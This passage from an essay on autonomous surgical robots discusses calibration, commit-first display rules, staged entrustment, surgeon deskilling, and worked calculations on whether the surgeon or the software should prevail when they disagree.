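Deferral depends on calibration, meaning that the robot's confidence matches its results. A well-calibrated robot succeeds at 90% of the actions it performs with 90% confidence. Empleo and colleagues note that many networks are overconfident, and that some are nearly as confident in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. Thompson and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement among their networks predicted failure poorly, but the change in disagreement after the first movement predicted it well. A plausible measure of confidence may therefore be of little use until someone has tested it against real failures.

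A robot can also be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident in some cases. Suppose it places 1,000 clips, each with 99% confidence, and misplaces ten. Its overall calibration is perfect, but if all ten errors occur among 50 clips in badly inflamed gallbladders, its error rate there is 20%, and a rule to stop below 95% confidence never applies.

Comparing the outputs of several networks can reveal unfamiliar situations, because the networks tend to disagree about them. However, networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same mistake and produce matching outputs. Empleo and colleagues therefore combine deferral with a fixed boundary, which doesn't depend on the robot detecting its own error.

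### What the surgeon sees, and when

When software gives advice, a commit-first rule can protect the surgeon's independent judgment. For example, the surgeon says which tube is the gallbladder's duct before the software's label appears. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives a reason to use this rule in training. If software immediately gives a resident the fracture type and a plan for fixing it, the resident may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them.

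A commit-first rule also makes agreement more informative. Suppose the surgeon and the software each misidentify the duct in 2% of cases, independently. If the surgeon looks at the label first and always accepts it, 2% of patients are in danger. If the surgeon commits first and the team clips only when the two agree, patients are in danger only when both are wrong, which happens in 0.04% of cases. The two disagree in about one case in 25, and the team can then X-ray the ducts or call a colleague. The real benefit would be smaller because inflamed tissue tends to mislead both.

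Cosma and colleagues recommend several other rules for displays in gallbladder surgery:

- The display should show uncertainty in a form the surgeon can understand quickly.
- It should distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred.
- It should avoid "green-light" wording that implies permission to cut.
- The surgeon should be able to hide the overlay and record a disagreement.
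- The software should give no answer when blood or smoke makes the picture unsuitable.

They also suggest that a brief prompt at a decision point may work better than colouring the picture throughout the operation.

The evidence for these rules is still thin. Of the 39 studies of gallbladder software that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had reached only offline tests or validation on the developers' own data, and six had shown that a system could run during live operations. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. The commit-first rule rests mainly on reasoning about how people learn and judge. It may make surgeons reluctant to give up an answer they have announced, and it is too slow for a sudden haemorrhage. It is better suited to a few irreversible decisions, such as placing the first clip, than to continuous guidance.

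### Independence earned task by task

Surgical trainees first watch, then operate under close supervision, and later under less supervision. Their teachers may trust them with one task but not another. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for treating AI tools the same way, and *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes judging how far to trust each tool with each task. Both papers concern software for medical education, so they support this approach for surgical robots only by analogy.

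Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises a licensing system for generative AI in medicine proposed by Eric Bressman and colleagues. A system would first pass technical tests, then work under supervision in accredited hospitals, a stage they compare to a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would grant its own privileges within that licence and could withdraw them. The system would repeat updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it. This goes further than the competency assessment the FDA is considering, because the system would have to keep demonstrating its competence to remain autonomous.

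For a robot that places clips, a hospital might use stages like these. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Stage | Robot | Surgeon | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows where it would place the clip | Places the clip | 300 consecutive proposals without choosing the wrong tube |
| 2 | Places one clip at a time | Approves each position | 300 consecutive clips without a serious error |
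| 3 | Places three clips in a row | Approves once, then watches | None: this is the highest stage |

If the robot made no errors in 300 attempts, the hospital could be 95% confident that its error rate in similar cases was below 1%. A serious error or a major software update would send the robot back a stage. If all its attempts were on uninflamed gallbladders, its new privilege would cover only those.

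The robot's record also has to match the task. The STAR robot's consistent stitching of pig bowel is a reason to trust it to stitch in similar conditions, but not to decide how much bowel to remove.

Human teachers don't always follow this logic. According to *ROBECS one*, most general surgery residents in one survey said that the attending surgeon's experience, not the resident's demonstrated skill, determined how long they operated at the console. When asked what earns a resident more independence, attendings cited the resident's skill and reputation, while residents cited the attending's confidence and time pressure. Time pressure could also lead people to promote a robot too early. A robot can at least log every attempt, so a committee can check whether it met the conditions.

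### Practice without the machine

As a robot is given more authority, the surgeon supervising it gets less practice. Velicki and colleagues want the clinical team to be "in command", meaning able to question the system, override it and carry on safely without it. In their view, a clinician who has to click "accept" without the time or information to object isn't exercising real oversight. They recommend periodically testing surgeons without AI on manual technique, conversion to open surgery, crisis management and decision-making. Simulations should include lost navigation, failed devices and deliberately wrong advice.

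Aviation already has such a system. Airline pilots regularly return to a simulator, where examiners simulate engine and instrument failures. In 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly held up, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

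If surgeons lose skills as pilots do, a test of clipping and sewing would miss the most important loss, so examiners should also test surgeons with the anatomical labels removed or falsified. The comparison is limited because steering an aircraft doesn't involve judging how hard to pull on tissue.

Practising on patients exposes them to extra risk if the robot is better at routine cases. In the earlier example, a surgeon's robot takes over 90 easy gallbladder removals a year, with a serious error rate of 0.2% against the surgeon's 1%. Doing nine of those cases by hand would add about 0.07 serious errors a year. If lack of practice raised the surgeon's error rate from 5% to 10% in ten hard cases a year, it would cause 0.5 extra errors a year. The manual cases are worthwhile if they prevent more than about a seventh of those extra errors. Simulator practice avoids the added risk to patients,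 though it may preserve less of the skill. Patients whose operation serves partly as practice should know that.

In a 2026 commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi, surgeons at Northwell Health in New York, write that they expect AI to standardise surgery and possibly improve its results. But they want safeguards so that surgeons can keep innovating and develop the expert judgment to oversee autonomous systems. Retesting alone wouldn't achieve this, because a surgeon could pass every test of the standard operation and still have little experience of departing from it.

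### When surgeon and machine disagree

These rules reduce disagreements but don't settle whose judgment should prevail when one occurs. Suppose that in each of 100 operations, the surgeon and the software separately judge whether it is safe to clip a certain tube. They agree in 80 cases and are right in 78 of those. In the other 20, they disagree, and the surgeon is right in 8 cases and the software in 12.

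If the surgeon always prevails, the team makes 78 + 8 = 86 correct decisions. If the software always prevails, it makes 78 + 12 = 90. In general:

*gain in accuracy from letting the surgeon prevail = d × (2p − 1)*

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the surgeon and the machine disagree, and *p* is the share of those disagreements in which the surgeon is right. If *d* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.4, the result is −0.04, or four fewer correct decisions per 100 cases than if the machine had the final say. The surgeon's final say improves accuracy only if *p* is above one half.

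A surgeon who always insists also gains nothing from the software, because the team then scores 86, the same as the surgeon alone. The final say is most valuable if the surgeon knows when to give way. If the surgeon held firm in six of the eight cases where they were right and gave way in nine of the other twelve, the team would score 93, better than either alone. The studies described earlier suggest that this is hard. Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted most wrong suggestions, and people working with AI have on average done worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

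#### Unequal harms

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements the software judges the clip safe and the surgeon wants to stop and check. Following the software would injure the main bile duct in 8 cases. Following the surgeon would cause 12 unnecessary checks of perhaps ten minutes each. The surgeon should clearly prevail, despite being wrong more often. The general condition is:

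*p × harm from wrongly following the software > (1 − p) × harm from wrongly following the surgeon*

If a bile duct injury is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the surgeon should prevail whenever *p* is above about 1%.

The same reasoning can also justify limiting the surgeon's authority. Suppose the surgeon wants to clip, the software warns against it, and the surgeon is right in 12 of 20 such cases. The software should be able to delay the clip even though the surgeon is right more often, because always letting the surgeon proceed would injure 8 patients to avoid 12 short delays.

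A universal human override treats an irreversible step that can wait the same way as an emergency such as a bleeding vessel. When the step can wait, a better rule would let either the surgeon or the software require a further check. The surgeon would also need a way to overrule a mistaken objection, such as getting a colleague's agreement. When a vessel is bleeding, waiting may do more harm than acting, and the software shouldn't be able to delay the surgeon. Even in calm conditions, surgeons would learn to dismiss the software's objections if they came too often.

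Hospitals would need good records to apply the test. With only 20 disagreements, a surgeon who was right in 8 could have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A commit-first rule would help by having surgeons record their judgment before seeing the software's answer. When there are more than two options, the surgeon and the software may both be wrong, and calling another surgeon may be better than following either.

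### Measured performance or a human decision

Some writers would base an AI system's authority on its results. An opinion article in The Fulcrum proposes that experts review anonymised recordings of operations without knowing whether a surgeon or an AI system performed them. Regulators would approve the system only if it consistently matched expert surgeons on quality, safety and outcomes. This would be fairer than asking surgeons to judge a system that could compete with them. However, reviewers might recognise a robot by its movements, and a few hundred recordings would provide little information about rare injuries.

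The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), written by an American policy group for state legislatures, would license autonomous medical AI by role and by the seriousness of the condition. It says that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. But it would require a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do. If authority should follow performance, reducing a machine's authority after bad results should be as easy as increasing it after good ones.

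The best argument on this side concerns patients who can't reach an expert. Dupont says many clinicians see a particular procedure only about ten times a year. If a robot gets better results than the local doctor at a hospital without an expert, a doctor who misuses the override harms patients, even if having a person in charge is reassuring.

Consent is one argument for having a human decide even if machines do better on average. A surgeon removing a cancerous prostate may have to choose between sparing a nerve that controls erections and cutting wider to be sure of removing the tumour. Software might predict both outcomes better than the surgeon, but the right choice depends on what the patient values. A robot could follow a preference the patient stated beforehand, so the surgeon's judgment matters most when the operation reveals a choice nobody discussed.

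The argument from accountability is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* accepts that AI might one day outperform surgeons and make supervision unnecessary, but holds the people who made or operated a robot culpable for its errors. They could be held responsible without being able to overrule each of the robot's actions. Under the licensing proposal that Penn LDI describes, developers would take on more liability as their systems gained autonomy in lower-risk functions.

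Unforeseen events are the strongest reason to keep a human decision. If the surgeon finds an artery in a place that none of the training recordings showed, nobody knows what *p* is, and the software's average accuracy is little help in estimating it for this patient. Innovation raises the same problem. If past performance decided disagreements, a surgeon trying a better technique would lose every one, because the technique has no results yet.

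A surgeon can describe any case as exceptional. A hospital that gives the software priority on a familiar task could therefore let the surgeon exempt a case only if they state the reason, such as a misplaced artery. Colleagues could later compare those reasons with recordings of the operations to see which exceptions helped the patient.
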